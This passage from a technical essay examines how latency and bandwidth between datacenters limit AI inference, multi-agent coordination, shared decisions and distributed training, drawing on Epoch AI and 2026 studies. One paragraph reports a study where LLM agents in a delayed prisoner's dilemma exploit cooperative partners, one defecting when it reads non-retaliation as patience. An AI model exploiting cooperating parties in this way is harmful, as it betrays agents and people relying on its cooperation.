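Suppose a single instance of Llama 3 70B ran on chips split evenly between Wisconsin and Atlanta. With tensor parallelism, which splits each calculation, the two halves would have to add up their partial results twice in each of 80 layers. Both can send at the same time, so each exchange takes 5.6 ms, the time of a one-way trip, and the 160 exchanges for each token take 0.9 seconds. The instance would produce about one token a second, slower than a person talks.

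Bandwidth contributes almost nothing to this delay. Each partial result is 16 kilobytes, which an 800 Gb/s channel sends in 0.16 microseconds. The result then takes about 34,000 times as long to arrive. Over WhiteFiber's 83 kilometers, the exchanges would take 66 ms per token, which is usable but slow. Across a hall, the light would need only 0.16 ms per token.

Pipeline parallelism tolerates delay much better because it splits the model between layers. Wisconsin could run the first 40 layers and Atlanta the other 40. For each token, the hidden state travels to Atlanta once, and the finished token must travel back before the first layers can start on the next one. This round trip adds 11 ms per token, which would slow an instance from 100 tokens a second to 47. The chips could work on other texts in the meantime, so the two sites together might produce nearly as many tokens as before, but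 with more instances, each running at about half the speed.

These delays recur for every token an instance writes, because each token depends on the one before it. When an instance reads a prompt, it can process thousands of tokens in parallel, so even the tensor-parallel version would add the 0.9-second delay only once for the whole prompt.

Speculative decoding can also reduce the waiting. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model then checks them in a single pass. If the large model accepted four tokens per pass, the tensor-parallel version would need 0.23 seconds per token instead of 0.9. Robbie Lindauer had suggested something very similar for giant computers in the mailing-list discussion with Sandberg. Each node would run the likely scenarios in advance and commit to the right one when confirmation arrived. Sandberg thought the long delays posed some problems but nothing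 unusual.

Splitting an instance of one of today's models between states would make it slower and gain nothing, because even a model with a trillion parameters fits into part of one rack. GeekWire describes the GPUs at Microsoft's two sites as sharing computing tasks in real time. This more likely refers to exchanges that happen once per training step, since the sites could hardly share the work on each layer. In practice, then, single instances stay within a site, and distance mainly affects communication between instances.

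### Would fast minds live close together?

The faster a mind runs, the longer a fixed delay feels to it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), using the example of an upload, or whole brain emulation. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces a passage about an emulation that runs at 10,000 times human speed and watches a dropped teacup fall for several hours. (From table height it would be closer to one hour.) At a million times human speed, Bostrom continues, sending oneself around the globe would feel about as long as a flight does now, and so would waiting for a phone call to get through. With ordinary fiber, the 100 ms to the far side of the Earth would feel like 28 hours. Bostrom therefore expects that very fast minds working as a team would move into computers in the same building.

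In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a whole society of brain emulations, called ems. He assumes that ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality as long as signals take less time than their reactions. To meet this way, an em running at 1,000 times human speed has to be within 15 kilometers of the others. Light takes 0.1 ms to travel that distance and back, which feels to such an em like a tenth of a second, roughly a human reaction time. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, ems typically run at this speed and crowd into a few very dense cities. In the book, faster ems and those with closely connected tasks are drawn to the city centers, though the very fastest often live at the edges.

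An em (an emulated human brain) that speeds up has to move closer to its colleagues, into more expensive space, and gains little if they stay slow. But even a cheap district could hold millions of ems close enough to communicate without noticeable delay, so an em might not need to be in the center.

Sandberg had approached the question more abstractly in the 1999 paper *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*. Its abstract, which Hanson (1999), in *New Article at Journal of Transhumanism*, posted to a mailing list, says that physics limits the possible forms of intelligent beings and their civilizations. *Matrioshka Brains*, a set of course notes that draws on the paper, gives a formula for how well a computer holds together:

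*S = size ÷ (time for one step × speed of signals)*

If *S* is small, the parts can act as a single system. If it is much larger than 1, some parts take several steps before signals from the others arrive. A human brain is about 10 centimeters across, takes about a millisecond per step and sends signals at 100 meters a second, so its *S* is 1.

For an AI instance, the result depends on what counts as a step. At 100 tokens a second, each token takes 10 ms, during which a signal in glass travels 2,000 kilometers. With tensor parallelism, the chips must exchange data 160 times per token, which leaves 62 microseconds for each exchange, enough for a signal to travel about 12 kilometers. If two instances send each other 500-token messages, a step is the five seconds it takes to write one message, and *S* would reach 1 only at a distance of a million kilometers.

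Large minds are possible if their parts don't all have to keep the same pace. In the blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg calculates that a planet-sized computer whose parts stay synchronized could take only about 25 steps a second. It could run much faster as a hierarchy of small units that are synchronized internally and communicate with each other more slowly. Current AI clusters look a lot like this, with tensor parallelism inside a rack and less frequent exchanges between sites.

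Others have expected distance to break up whole societies. *Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the time a message takes by the time a thought takes. When messengers needed months to cross a continent, this ratio was over a billion, and groups developed separate languages and cultures. Today's networks have brought it down to a few hundred. For minds a million times faster than ours, it would rise again to about a hundred million, roughly its level before the telegraph, and the post predicts that cultures would split again. Henson makes a similar argument in *Henson On Ems*, a post on Hanson's blog, and says that the Roman Empire broke up partly because its communications failed.

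How strongly fast minds would cluster seems to depend more on how quickly their work goes out of date than on how bored they get. Several readers of the LessWrong post objected that an AI could simply wait, which is fair if the only drawback of the delay is lost time. Another commenter gave the example of electronic markets, where trading machines more than a few kilometers apart already can't usefully consult each other because prices change before the message arrives.

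The delays are tiny compared with the time today's instances spend writing. At 100 tokens a second, an instance produces ten tokens, or seven or eight words, during a 100 ms round trip across the Pacific. Two instances that take turns writing 500-token messages would spend ten seconds writing each pair of messages and a tenth of a second waiting for them to cross, so distance would slow them down by 1%. Epoch AI similarly notes that a closer datacenter saves users perhaps 25 ms, while models often take seconds to start answering.

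At 1,000 times that speed, an instance could write 10,000 tokens, a long report, during the same round trip. The pair would write their two messages in 10 ms and then wait 100 ms for them to cross, so they would spend 91% of the time waiting. That share would be 53% between Wisconsin and Atlanta and about 8% over 83 kilometers. These instances could be farther apart than Hanson's 15 kilometers because they exchange finished messages, while ems in a meeting react to each other constantly. Bostrom's argument does apply at this speed, but communication between an instance's own chips would be a tighter limit. With a model like Llama and tensor parallelism, each exchange between chips would have to finish in about 62 nanoseconds, even if computing took no time. Light in glass travels 12 meters in that time.

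### Agreement between sites

Some tasks require instances to agree on something, such as which instance may edit a shared file. Suppose an instance in Wisconsin tries to claim the file. An instance in Atlanta may have claimed it 3 ms earlier, and notice of that claim would still be in transit. The Wisconsin instance can be sure of its claim only after it sends a message to Atlanta and receives a reply, which takes at least 11 ms.

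The sites can avoid some of these trips by dividing up the decisions beforehand. If the Wisconsin site makes every decision about a particular file, instances there don't have to ask Atlanta, but instances in Atlanta still have to ask Wisconsin. Averaging weight changes is also easier, because the sites don't have to agree on anything during the exchange. Each site sends its changes, and all sites apply the same formula to the changes they receive, so a one-way trip is enough when nothing goes wrong. A site that needs to confirm its changes arrived still has to wait for a reply.

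With three or more sites, one site commonly proposes a decision and waits until a majority, including itself, has accepted it. Any two majorities share at least one site, so two conflicting proposals can't both pass. If a company added a third site across the Pacific, Wisconsin would need only Atlanta's answer, and the distant site could catch up later. The sites could then make about 89 decisions a second when each depends on the one before, compared with ten for two sites on opposite sides of the Pacific. But each decision can cover thousands of items, so the delay limits how quickly the sites can react to each other more than how much they can decide.

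When a link between sites fails, an answer may take hours to arrive. The CAP theorem, which the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000 and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002, states that no system can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once. Consistency means that every site answers as if there were a single, up-to-date copy of the data. Availability means that every working site answers every request. Partition tolerance means that the system keeps its other guarantees even if the network loses all messages between some of the sites. A group that is cut off in this way therefore has to give up either consistency or availability until the link is restored.

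For the proof, suppose both sites have a record that a shared budget contains $1 million. The link fails, an instance in Wisconsin spends the money, and somebody then asks an instance in Atlanta how much is left. The Atlanta instance can't distinguish this situation from one in which nobody has spent anything. If it answers "$1 million", the group loses consistency, and if it refuses to answer until the link is back, the group loses availability. Links do fail, so in practice the choice is between consistency and availability.

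Majority voting reduces availability somewhat. If three sites share the budget and one is cut off, the other two can keep spending, but the isolated one has to stop. With only two sites, neither has a majority alone, so both must stop if the link between them fails. This is one reason to add a third site, even if it does little besides vote.

Which property to give up depends on whether the sites can resolve their differences afterwards. Two groups of instances studying the same disease can keep working during the failure and combine their notes when the link comes back, and replicas of a model can try to do the same with their weight changes. But if both groups have spent the same million dollars, combining their records won't resolve the conflict.

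## Sending text and working memory between sites

Text needs so little bandwidth that millions of instances could exchange it between sites. A model's vocabulary is a numbered list of tokens, so an instance can send a token by sending its number. If the list has 262,208 entries, each number takes about 18 bits. An instance that writes 100 tokens a second then produces 1.8 kilobits a second (kb/s), ten thousand instances produce 18 Mb/s, and a million produce 1.8 Gb/s. The 10 Gb/s business connection in Epoch AI's example could carry the output of five million instances.

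Text also gives each instance a much smaller advantage over people than Hinton's trillions of bits. The 1.8 kb/s is about 46 times the 39 bits a second of human speech, and part of it is redundancy that compression would remove. But instances read very fast. The trillion-parameter model in *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) reads 32,768 tokens in 1.84 seconds on eight H200 GPUs, which are from the generation before Blackwell. It reads roughly 13,000 words a second, about 3,000 times as fast as people do.

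### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. An agent is an instance that uses tools and works toward a goal over many steps. These agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), they took 88 hours, sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens.

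All that output averaged 410,000 tokens a second, or 7.4 Mb/s, which a home internet connection could carry. Most of it must have been the agents' own reasoning, since otherwise the average message would have been 48,000 tokens long. If messages averaged 1,000 tokens (OpenAI doesn't give their length), they needed about 0.15 Mb/s, as much as one music stream.

Sending the agents' text between sites would have been a trivial part of the budget. Across all the problems OpenAI tried, the agents wrote about 300 billion tokens, or 675 gigabytes. Sending all of that to another site would cost around $60 at 9 cents a gigabyte, a common cloud price. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck puts the computing cost at several million dollars.

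OpenAI divided the agents into groups and let them send messages within their own group. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether they all ran at one site. Much less information passed between groups. Researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into prompts for the others. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compares the team to a bumble bee cross-pollinating the groups.

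Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler version of the problem, which has no viscosity, after about 50 hours of work. OpenAI then gave their solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. This was one of the most valuable transfers and probably one of the smallest. A 100-page proof takes up a few hundred kilobytes, so the solution could have reached any site on Earth in a fraction of a second.

If every agent had received every message, reading them would have become a problem long before bandwidth did. Together the agents sent 8.5 messages a second, so at 1,000 tokens per message, each agent would have had to read 8,500 tokens a second. Eight H200s can process tokens that fast, but the messages would fill a 128K-token context, the most text many models can take into account at once, in 15 seconds. A group this large has to filter and summarize its messages however fast its network is.

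OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through. If the agents were running at several sites, the new weights were probably the largest thing the company had to send. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes, while 2.7 million messages of 1,000 tokens each take up 6 gigabytes.

### Waiting for replies

Distance can still slow a team down if its members often have to wait for each other. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) uses the term *reasoning dependency* for when an agent needs information or a result from another before it can take its next step. The slowdown depends on how many such waits a task involves.

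Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with small teams on six sets of tasks, giving both the same total number of tokens. A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. Teams whose members wrote to each other directly took 26, and teams that also had a coordinator took 44. If all 44 turns had to wait for a round trip across the Pacific, the delays would add 4.4 seconds to a trial. Writing the average 4,800 tokens takes 48 seconds at 100 tokens a second, so the trial would take about 9% longer. Between Wisconsin and Atlanta, it would take 1% longer.

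Larger teams would wait more often, because the number of turns grew as roughly the 1.7th power of team size. The fitted curve gives 157 turns for ten agents, or at most 16 seconds of waiting across the Pacific. The estimate extrapolates from smaller teams, and agents can often do other work while they wait.

Whether the extra communication helped depended on the task. A coordinated team did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts. On a planning task in which each step depends on the last, agents that didn't communicate did 70% worse than a single agent, and teams that communicated did at least 39% worse. On average, teams performed about the same as a single agent (−0.3%). Kim and colleagues also report that success levels off at about 0.39 messages per turn, but the evidence for that number is thin. The three kinds of team that exchanged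 messages averaged 0.24, 0.39 and 0.41 per turn and succeeded in 45%, 46% and 48% of trials.

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, logged messages and file use in 1,902 runs of programming tasks. On a task with 16 steps, teams of four sent an average of 21 messages, while teams of eight and teams of sixteen each averaged 47. The largest teams mostly sent messages to the whole team instead of to individual agents.

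On another task, each agent knew only part of a specification. Teams of eight sent about 10,500 tokens of messages per run, or 24 kilobytes, while the model reprocessed about 10.5 million tokens of stored context. If the agents had been at different sites, only the messages and shared files would have had to travel between them.

Shared files suit distant sites especially well because a file crosses the link only once, however many agents there read it. When Destefanis and Aste required teams to coordinate through files, the eight-agent teams cut their message tokens to 1,700 and their total output by 42%. But on a task where agents already passed results through files, the same rule raised output by 10%.

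Some failures had nothing to do with the amount of communication. Destefanis and Aste gave ten teams of eight agents an invoice calculation, with one step for each agent. All ten teams discussed rounding, but they failed because they didn't settle whether to round at every step or only at the end. Teams of two and four agents succeeded nine times out of ten on the same calculation.

Experiments with robots also suggest that more or faster conversation soon stops helping. In *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks* (2026), extra rounds of dialogue between robot arms quickly stopped improving results, while each round lengthened the text the agents had to process. *CommCP* (2026) reports that robot teams with faster messaging made quicker progress early on, but given enough time, teams with slower messaging reached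 almost the same success rate.

Delay may do more harm when agents have conflicting goals. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had pairs of agents play a continuous prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting a cooperative partner but both do badly if neither cooperates. Each agent chose a move every second and was told to maximize its own reward. Cooperation fell sharply when agents saw their partner's moves 5 or 10 seconds late, because an agent could exploit its partner for a while before the partner retaliated. One agent interpreted the lack of retaliation as patience and defected.

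Cooperation partly recovered at delays of 15 or 20 seconds. Nishimoto and colleagues attribute this to slower chains of retaliation. The short games may have contributed, since 60 seconds leaves little time for such chains when each response takes 20 seconds.

A 5-second delay is a hundred times as long as a signal needs to cross the Pacific, so the result is weak evidence about today's agents at distant sites. The important quantity is probably the ratio of the delay to the time between decisions, which was five to one here. Agents that made a decision every 10 ms would have the same ratio across the Pacific. Copies with a common goal would also have less reason to exploit each other.

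### The size of an instance's working memory

An instance could receive the KV cache that another instance has built from a text instead of reading the text itself. Kim and colleagues suggest that sharing internal states might avoid much of the overhead of communicating in words. But the cache is far larger than the text, so this would require sending much more data between sites.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a model with 72 billion parameters that they trained over the ordinary internet. Like Llama 3 70B, it has 80 layers that each store 2,048 numbers per token, so its KV cache also takes up 328 kilobytes per token. For a text of 32,768 tokens, the cache takes up 10.7 gigabytes, while the text itself takes up 74 kilobytes. (Lidin and colleagues pre-trained their model on passages of only 2,048 tokens, but other models of the same design handle texts this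 long.)

The receiver can also get the text and rebuild the cache. This takes about 6 quadrillion arithmetic operations, which eight H200s at half their peak speed can do in about 1.5 seconds. The table compares the two options, leaving out the time the signal spends in the fiber:

| Link | Send the cache | Send the text and rebuild the cache |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink in a rack, 7.2 Tb/s | 12 ms | 1.5 seconds |
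| Network card at one site, 800 Gb/s | 0.11 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| 10 Gb/s between sites | 8.6 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| 500 Mb/s between sites | 2.9 minutes | 1.5 seconds |

Sending the text takes about a millisecond even at 500 Mb/s, so practically all of the time in the last column is spent computing. The two options are equally fast at about 57 Gb/s, and sending the text is faster on a slower link.

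For copies with the same weights, sending the text instead of the cache loses almost nothing. An instance computes its cache from the text in its context, and another copy that processes the same text computes the same cache, apart from small rounding differences. The text is 146,000 times smaller than the cache. The sender must include everything in its context, including its instructions, tool results and private reasoning. A copy on another continent could then take over the instance's work, with all of its working memory, after receiving 74 kilobytes and computing for a second or two.

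When OpenAI moved its agents to a newer version of the model, the old version's caches no longer matched the new weights, but the agents' notes and messages were still readable.

The links between rented machines are often too slow for sending caches even inside one datacenter. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *SMARTGEN* that many cloud GPU machines have network links of only 10 to 35 Gb/s. In their tests over a 25 Gb/s link, sending the cache for 48K tokens took 6.5 times as long as computing it. They assumed that 75% of each prompt was already in the cache, so the GPUs computed only the remaining quarter but sent the whole cache.

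Their remedy is to send the most important parts of the cache first and fetch other parts when the model needs them. This cut the wait for the second token of an answer by a factor of up to 4.3. It would work badly over long distances, because a missing part can delay any attention layer by a full round trip. With 80 layers and an 11 ms round trip between Wisconsin and Atlanta, the model could take 0.9 seconds to generate a single token while the rest of the cache was still arriving.

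### Reading at one site and writing at another

*Prefill-as-a-Service*, by researchers at the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, shows that newer model designs make it much easier to send KV caches between datacenters. A model answers a request by first reading the prompt and building the KV cache, a stage called prefill, and then writing the answer one token at a time, a stage called decode. Prefill needs fast arithmetic and decode needs fast memory, so companies often run them on separate machines and have to move every cache from the prefill machine to the decode machine.

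The paper measures how much bandwidth this takes with a simple ratio:

*cache per second = size of the cache ÷ time for prefill*

If the link carries less data than the prefill machines produce, finished caches pile up and the machines eventually have to wait. When the link speed matches the rate at which they produce cache data, which was 57 Gb/s for the 72-billion-parameter model, sending a cache takes as long as rebuilding it on similar hardware.

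Most language models have used full attention, in which every new token draws on the keys and values of all earlier ones, so the cache grows with every token. The paper calls models that use it in every layer "dense". Hybrid models use full attention in only some layers, perhaps one in four or one in eight. The other layers keep either a summary of fixed size or the keys and values of recent tokens only, and stop growing. The researchers measured both kinds of model on eight H200s per instance. The last column multiplies the 32K result by the 64 instances that fit on 512 GPUs:

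| Model | Attention | 32K-token prompts | 128K-token prompts | 512 GPUs, 32K-token prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Dense | 59.9 Gb/s | 47.8 Gb/s | 3.8 Tb/s |
| Qwen3-235B | Dense | 33.4 Gb/s | 21.5 Gb/s | 2.1 Tb/s |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Hybrid | 8.3 Gb/s | 7.5 Gb/s | 530 Gb/s |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Hybrid | 4.7 Gb/s | 4.7 Gb/s | 300 Gb/s |
| Kimi Linear | Hybrid | 3.9 Gb/s | 4.9 Gb/s | 250 Gb/s |
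| Ring-2.5-1T | Hybrid | 2.6 Gb/s | 1.5 Gb/s | 170 Gb/s |

Smaller caches account for only part of the difference. A model that takes longer to read a prompt also produces less cache per second, and Ring-2.5-1T, with a trillion parameters, is by far the largest of the six. Still, the paper estimates that Ring's design makes its cache about 36 times smaller than a conventional design would, with a factor of 8 from having few full-attention layers and 4.5 from storing keys and values in compressed form.

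The paper treats 3.8 Tb/s as too much to send between datacenters. It is too much for the connections most companies can rent, but it would use only 7.5% of the capacity of one of Meta's fiber pairs. The rate works out to 7.5 Gb/s per GPU, compared with 0.3 Gb/s for Ring. The 2 Gb/s per GPU calculated earlier for Microsoft's AI WAN would be enough for any of the hybrid models but neither of the dense ones.

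To estimate the benefits, the researchers used their own trillion-parameter hybrid model and two clusters joined by a link of about 100 Gb/s. One cluster had 32 H200s, which only processed long prompts. The other had 64 H20s, which are slower at arithmetic. These processed the short prompts and generated all the answers. The best plan was to send prompts of more than 19.4K tokens to the H200s. Those prompts made up about half of all requests and averaged 44K tokens. Sending their caches to the H20s took 13 Gb/s, or 13% of the link's capacity.

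| Setup | Requests per second | Mean wait for first token | Wait at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 H20s | 2.11 | 4.44 seconds | 9.73 seconds |
| 32 H200s read every prompt, 64 H20s write | 2.45 | 1.74 seconds | 3.51 seconds |
| 32 H200s read long prompts only, 64 H20s do the rest | 3.24 | 2.22 seconds | 3.51 seconds |

The selective setup handles 54% more requests than the 96 H20s and 32% more than the setup that sends every prompt to the H200s. Much of the 54% comes from using faster and more expensive chips, and at equal cost the gain is about 15%. These results are predictions for steady traffic, which the researchers calculated with a mathematical model after measuring how fast the language model runs on the hardware. Sudden bursts of traffic could make the real gain smaller.

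Distance would hardly affect the scheme if the bandwidth were available. With reading at one site and writing at the other, the data crosses the link only once per request, at the start, so sending it across an ocean would add about 50 ms to an average wait of 2.2 seconds. Splitting an instance's layers between sites instead would delay every token.

The smaller caches also affect whether it is faster to send the cache or the text. For 32K tokens, the cache of the researchers' own model takes up 735 megabytes, compared with 10.7 gigabytes for the much smaller 72-billion-parameter model. A 10 Gb/s link can carry the 735-megabyte cache in 0.6 seconds, which is faster than rebuilding it from the text in 1.84 seconds. At 500 Mb/s the transfer takes 12 seconds, so sending the text is still faster.

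### Passing hidden states directly

Researchers are also developing ways for models to communicate through their internal states. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) presents a method that converts one model's KV cache into a form that another model can combine with its own. Sharing a cache normally requires matching models, but this method works between different ones. The paper reports better results and higher efficiency than exchanging text. The efficiency gain could easily disappear over a slow link, because the method still sends a cache, which is much larger than text.

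Instances could also pass on hidden states, which take up 16 kilobytes per token for one layer of the 72-billion-parameter model. This table shows the bandwidth that instances would need to share their internal states continuously while writing 100 tokens a second. It assumes that each instance sends one copy to the other site:

| What each instance sends | Per token | One instance | 10,000 instances | A million instances |
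|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 18 bits | 1.8 kb/s | 18 Mb/s | 1.8 Gb/s |
| Hidden states from one layer | 16 kilobytes | 13 Mb/s | 130 Gb/s | 13 Tb/s |
| KV cache, Moonshot's hybrid model | 17 kilobytes | 14 Mb/s | 140 Gb/s | 14 Tb/s |
| KV cache, 72-billion-parameter model | 328 kilobytes | 260 Mb/s | 2.6 Tb/s | 260 Tb/s |

These are large numbers for a rented connection but not for a company with its own fiber. A million instances could send their hidden states over a quarter of one Meta fiber pair, and at 400 Tb/s even the largest caches would fit on Microsoft's network. Memory at the receiving site would be a bigger problem. If 10,000 instances each had a 10.7-gigabyte cache, holding them would take all the memory of more than 370 Rubin GPUs.

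It is unclear how much a receiver would gain from being sent hidden states. As long as an instance reasons in text, a copy can reconstruct its hidden states from that text, so sending them saves computing time but adds no information. If models did much of their reasoning in hidden states without writing it down, the text would leave out part of that reasoning, and sharing it in full would require sending thousands of times as much data.

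Instances that shared hidden states closely enough to resemble a single mind would be more sensitive to delay than instances that exchanged text messages. If two instances each needed the other's latest hidden state before writing their next token, each could write about 100 tokens a second in the same building, 64 between Wisconsin and Atlanta, and only 17 across the Pacific. A pair exchanging 500-token messages across the Pacific would lose just 1% of its speed. Faster chips would barely help the pair sharing hidden states across the Pacific. Even if computing took no time, each instance could write at most 20 tokens a second, because each hidden state takes 50 ms to arrive.

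## Training one model across sites with an exchange at every step

Copies that train together can tolerate much more delay than copies that share hidden states as they write, because they exchange data only once per training step, and a step can take several seconds. Each exchange is much larger, though, because the copies have to combine their entire gradients. Whether one model can train at several sites therefore depends mainly on how long a step takes and how much bandwidth connects the sites.

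### How the copies stay identical

With data parallelism, each site computes a gradient from its share of the batch, which is the text the model processes in one training step. The sites then average their gradients in an all-reduce and apply the same update, which keeps their copies of the model identical.

A site with twice as many chips can take twice as much of the batch, and its gradient then counts double in the average. The average matches the gradient a single campus would have computed from the whole batch, apart from tiny rounding differences. Training this way can take longer, but it doesn't make the model worse. Engineers call this synchronous training because no site starts a new step until the exchange is complete.

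If 23 sites sent their gradients directly to one another, each would send 22 copies. A ring all-reduce needs far less traffic. Suppose sites A, B and C form a ring and cut their gradients into three chunks. A sends its chunk 1 to B, B sends its chunk 2 to C, and C sends its chunk 3 to A, at the same time. Each site adds its own numbers to the chunk it receives and passes the sum on. C now has the complete total for chunk 1, A has it for chunk 2, and B has it for chunk 3. Two more rounds carry these totals to every site. Each site has then sent four chunks, or one and a third gradients. With *M* sites, each sends 2 × (*M* − 1) ÷ *M* gradients, which is always less than two.

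Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, show that if *M* machines hold one number each, they must send at least *M* − 1 messages before any of them has the total, and another *M* − 1 before they all do. The only way to need fewer is to have the network do the addition. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) proposes programmable chips along the route that add the gradients in transit, so that each site would send its gradient once and receive the total once.

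Epoch AI assumes a ring that runs in both directions at the same time. Each link then carries about one gradient each way, and the data needs to travel the length of the ring only once. As with any message, the time for an exchange is

*delay + (parameters × bits per parameter) ÷ bandwidth*

Over an ordinary business connection with 10 Gb/s of bandwidth and a 100 ms delay, sites sending 16 bits per parameter can exchange a gradient within a second only if the model has at most 560 million parameters.

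### Why the batch can't be as large as one likes

A larger batch gives the sites more time between exchanges. Doubling it doubles the computation in each step and, for the same amount of training text, halves the number of steps. If batches could grow without limit, even slow links would be fast enough.

The limit exists because a gradient is a noisy estimate, based on only a sample of text. More text makes it more accurate, but as with opinion polls, there comes a point where a bigger sample hardly changes the answer. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula for this from McCandlish and colleagues:

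*improvement per step = largest possible improvement ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)*

The noise scale is measured in tokens, like the batch size, and is larger when gradients vary more between pieces of text. A batch of this size gets half of the largest possible improvement. A batch ten times as large gets 91% of it, so the chips do ten times the work for 1.8 times the progress. The critical batch size is the size beyond which returns diminish like this. It grows as a model improves, because the remaining errors are subtler and take more text to detect.

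Once a developer has chosen the batch size, the amount of text and the length of the training run, the time available for each batch follows:

*time per batch = training time × tokens per batch ÷ total tokens*

### Ten gigawatts at 23 sites

Epoch AI applied this reasoning to a training run that would need 10 gigawatts (GW) of power, more than the largest power plant in the United States can generate. Its design puts datacenters next to 23 existing gas plants with 300 to 800 megawatts (MW) of spare capacity each, from Illinois to Pennsylvania and Georgia, and connects them with a 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber. Together they would hold about 51,000 GB200 racks, or 3.7 million GPUs. (These particular plants probably couldn't lend out that much power. Epoch AI uses them to show that enough exists in the region.)

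In 100 days, the sites could perform 5 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, about 100 times as many as went into Grok 4, the largest training run when Epoch AI published the design in October 2025. The model would have 72 trillion parameters and learn from 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates a batch size of 1.1 billion tokens by extrapolating from research by Bergsma and colleagues, who found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of text. Training would then take 1.8 million steps, which leaves just under 5 seconds for each.

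The gradient comes to 1.15 quadrillion bits. A 6 Pb/s link takes 190 ms to send that much, and the trip around the ring adds 24 ms, for a total of about 220 ms. Even if every chip sat idle during every exchange, the run would take at most 5% longer, or five days. The sites could avoid some of this delay because each one computes its gradient layer by layer, starting with the last layer, and can send the finished parts while it works on the rest.

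Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for burying the fiber and $120 million for 240 switches at each site. The buildings would cost around $90 billion and the racks another $150 billion, so the network would add less than 1% to the cost of construction. But the estimate seems to leave out transceivers. Each site would need 15,000 transceivers at 800 Gb/s for its two links, or 345,000 across all 23 sites. At a guessed price of $5,000 each, they would add $1.7 billion. The network would then cost about 2% as much as the buildings, which is still a small price for access to 23 separate power supplies.

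### What the design depends on

The result is most sensitive to the batch size. Nobody has trained a language model on 2,000 trillion tokens, and the largest batch used for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was 63 million tokens. A formula from Zhang and colleagues, which Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* quotes, gives a critical batch size of about 280 million tokens for this much text. The table shows how much longer the run would take with each batch size if none of the communication overlapped with computing:

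| Tokens per batch | Time per batch | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion (Epoch AI) | 4.8 seconds | 5% |
| 280 million (Zhang and colleagues' formula) | 1.2 seconds | 18% |
| 63 million (DeepSeek-V3) | 0.27 seconds | 79% |

In the last row, the delay alone would add 9%, so extra bandwidth could not bring the loss down to 5%. That row is probably too pessimistic, since DeepSeek-V3 was trained on less than a hundredth as much text and its developers may not have used the largest batch they could. But the range is wide, and the critical batch size for such a run is unknown.

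Bandwidth matters almost as much. At 400 Tb/s between neighboring sites, which is Guthrie's figure for Microsoft's AI WAN, an exchange would take 2.9 seconds and could lengthen the run by 61%. Epoch AI assumes 6 Pb/s, which is realistic for a company willing to build it, since Meta already reports more than that between some of its regions.

The mixture-of-experts model uses only 4 trillion of its 72 trillion parameters for each token, but the sites have to exchange gradients for all 72 trillion. A 4-trillion-parameter model that used all its parameters for each token would need the same amount of computing, but its exchanges would take only 35 ms.

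Today's models may not need anything on this scale. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. That is at most a 500th of what Epoch AI's design could deliver. On similar hardware, a run of 10²⁶ operations over 100 days would need about 20 MW, which a single building can supply. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, cites a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error. A commenter on that post points out that the largest Claude models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

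### The same method on home connections

Synchronous training of a large model over home internet connections is impractical. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates the training time for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, on machines that can each upload 60 Mb/s. Each machine moves about two gradients' worth of data per exchange, at 32 bits per parameter, so one exchange takes 8 days. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens requires 235,000 batches, with an exchange for each, so the run would take 5,000 years.

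Sending 16 bits per parameter would cut this to about 2,500 years. On the 6 Pb/s links of the 10 GW design, the same model's 16-bit gradient would take less than 2 ms to send, plus the delay. Over home connections, a model could have only about 600 million parameters if each exchange had to finish within ten minutes. Training a larger model over those connections means exchanging gradients less often or compressing them heavily, and both can affect how well the model learns.

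### Tests and real training runs

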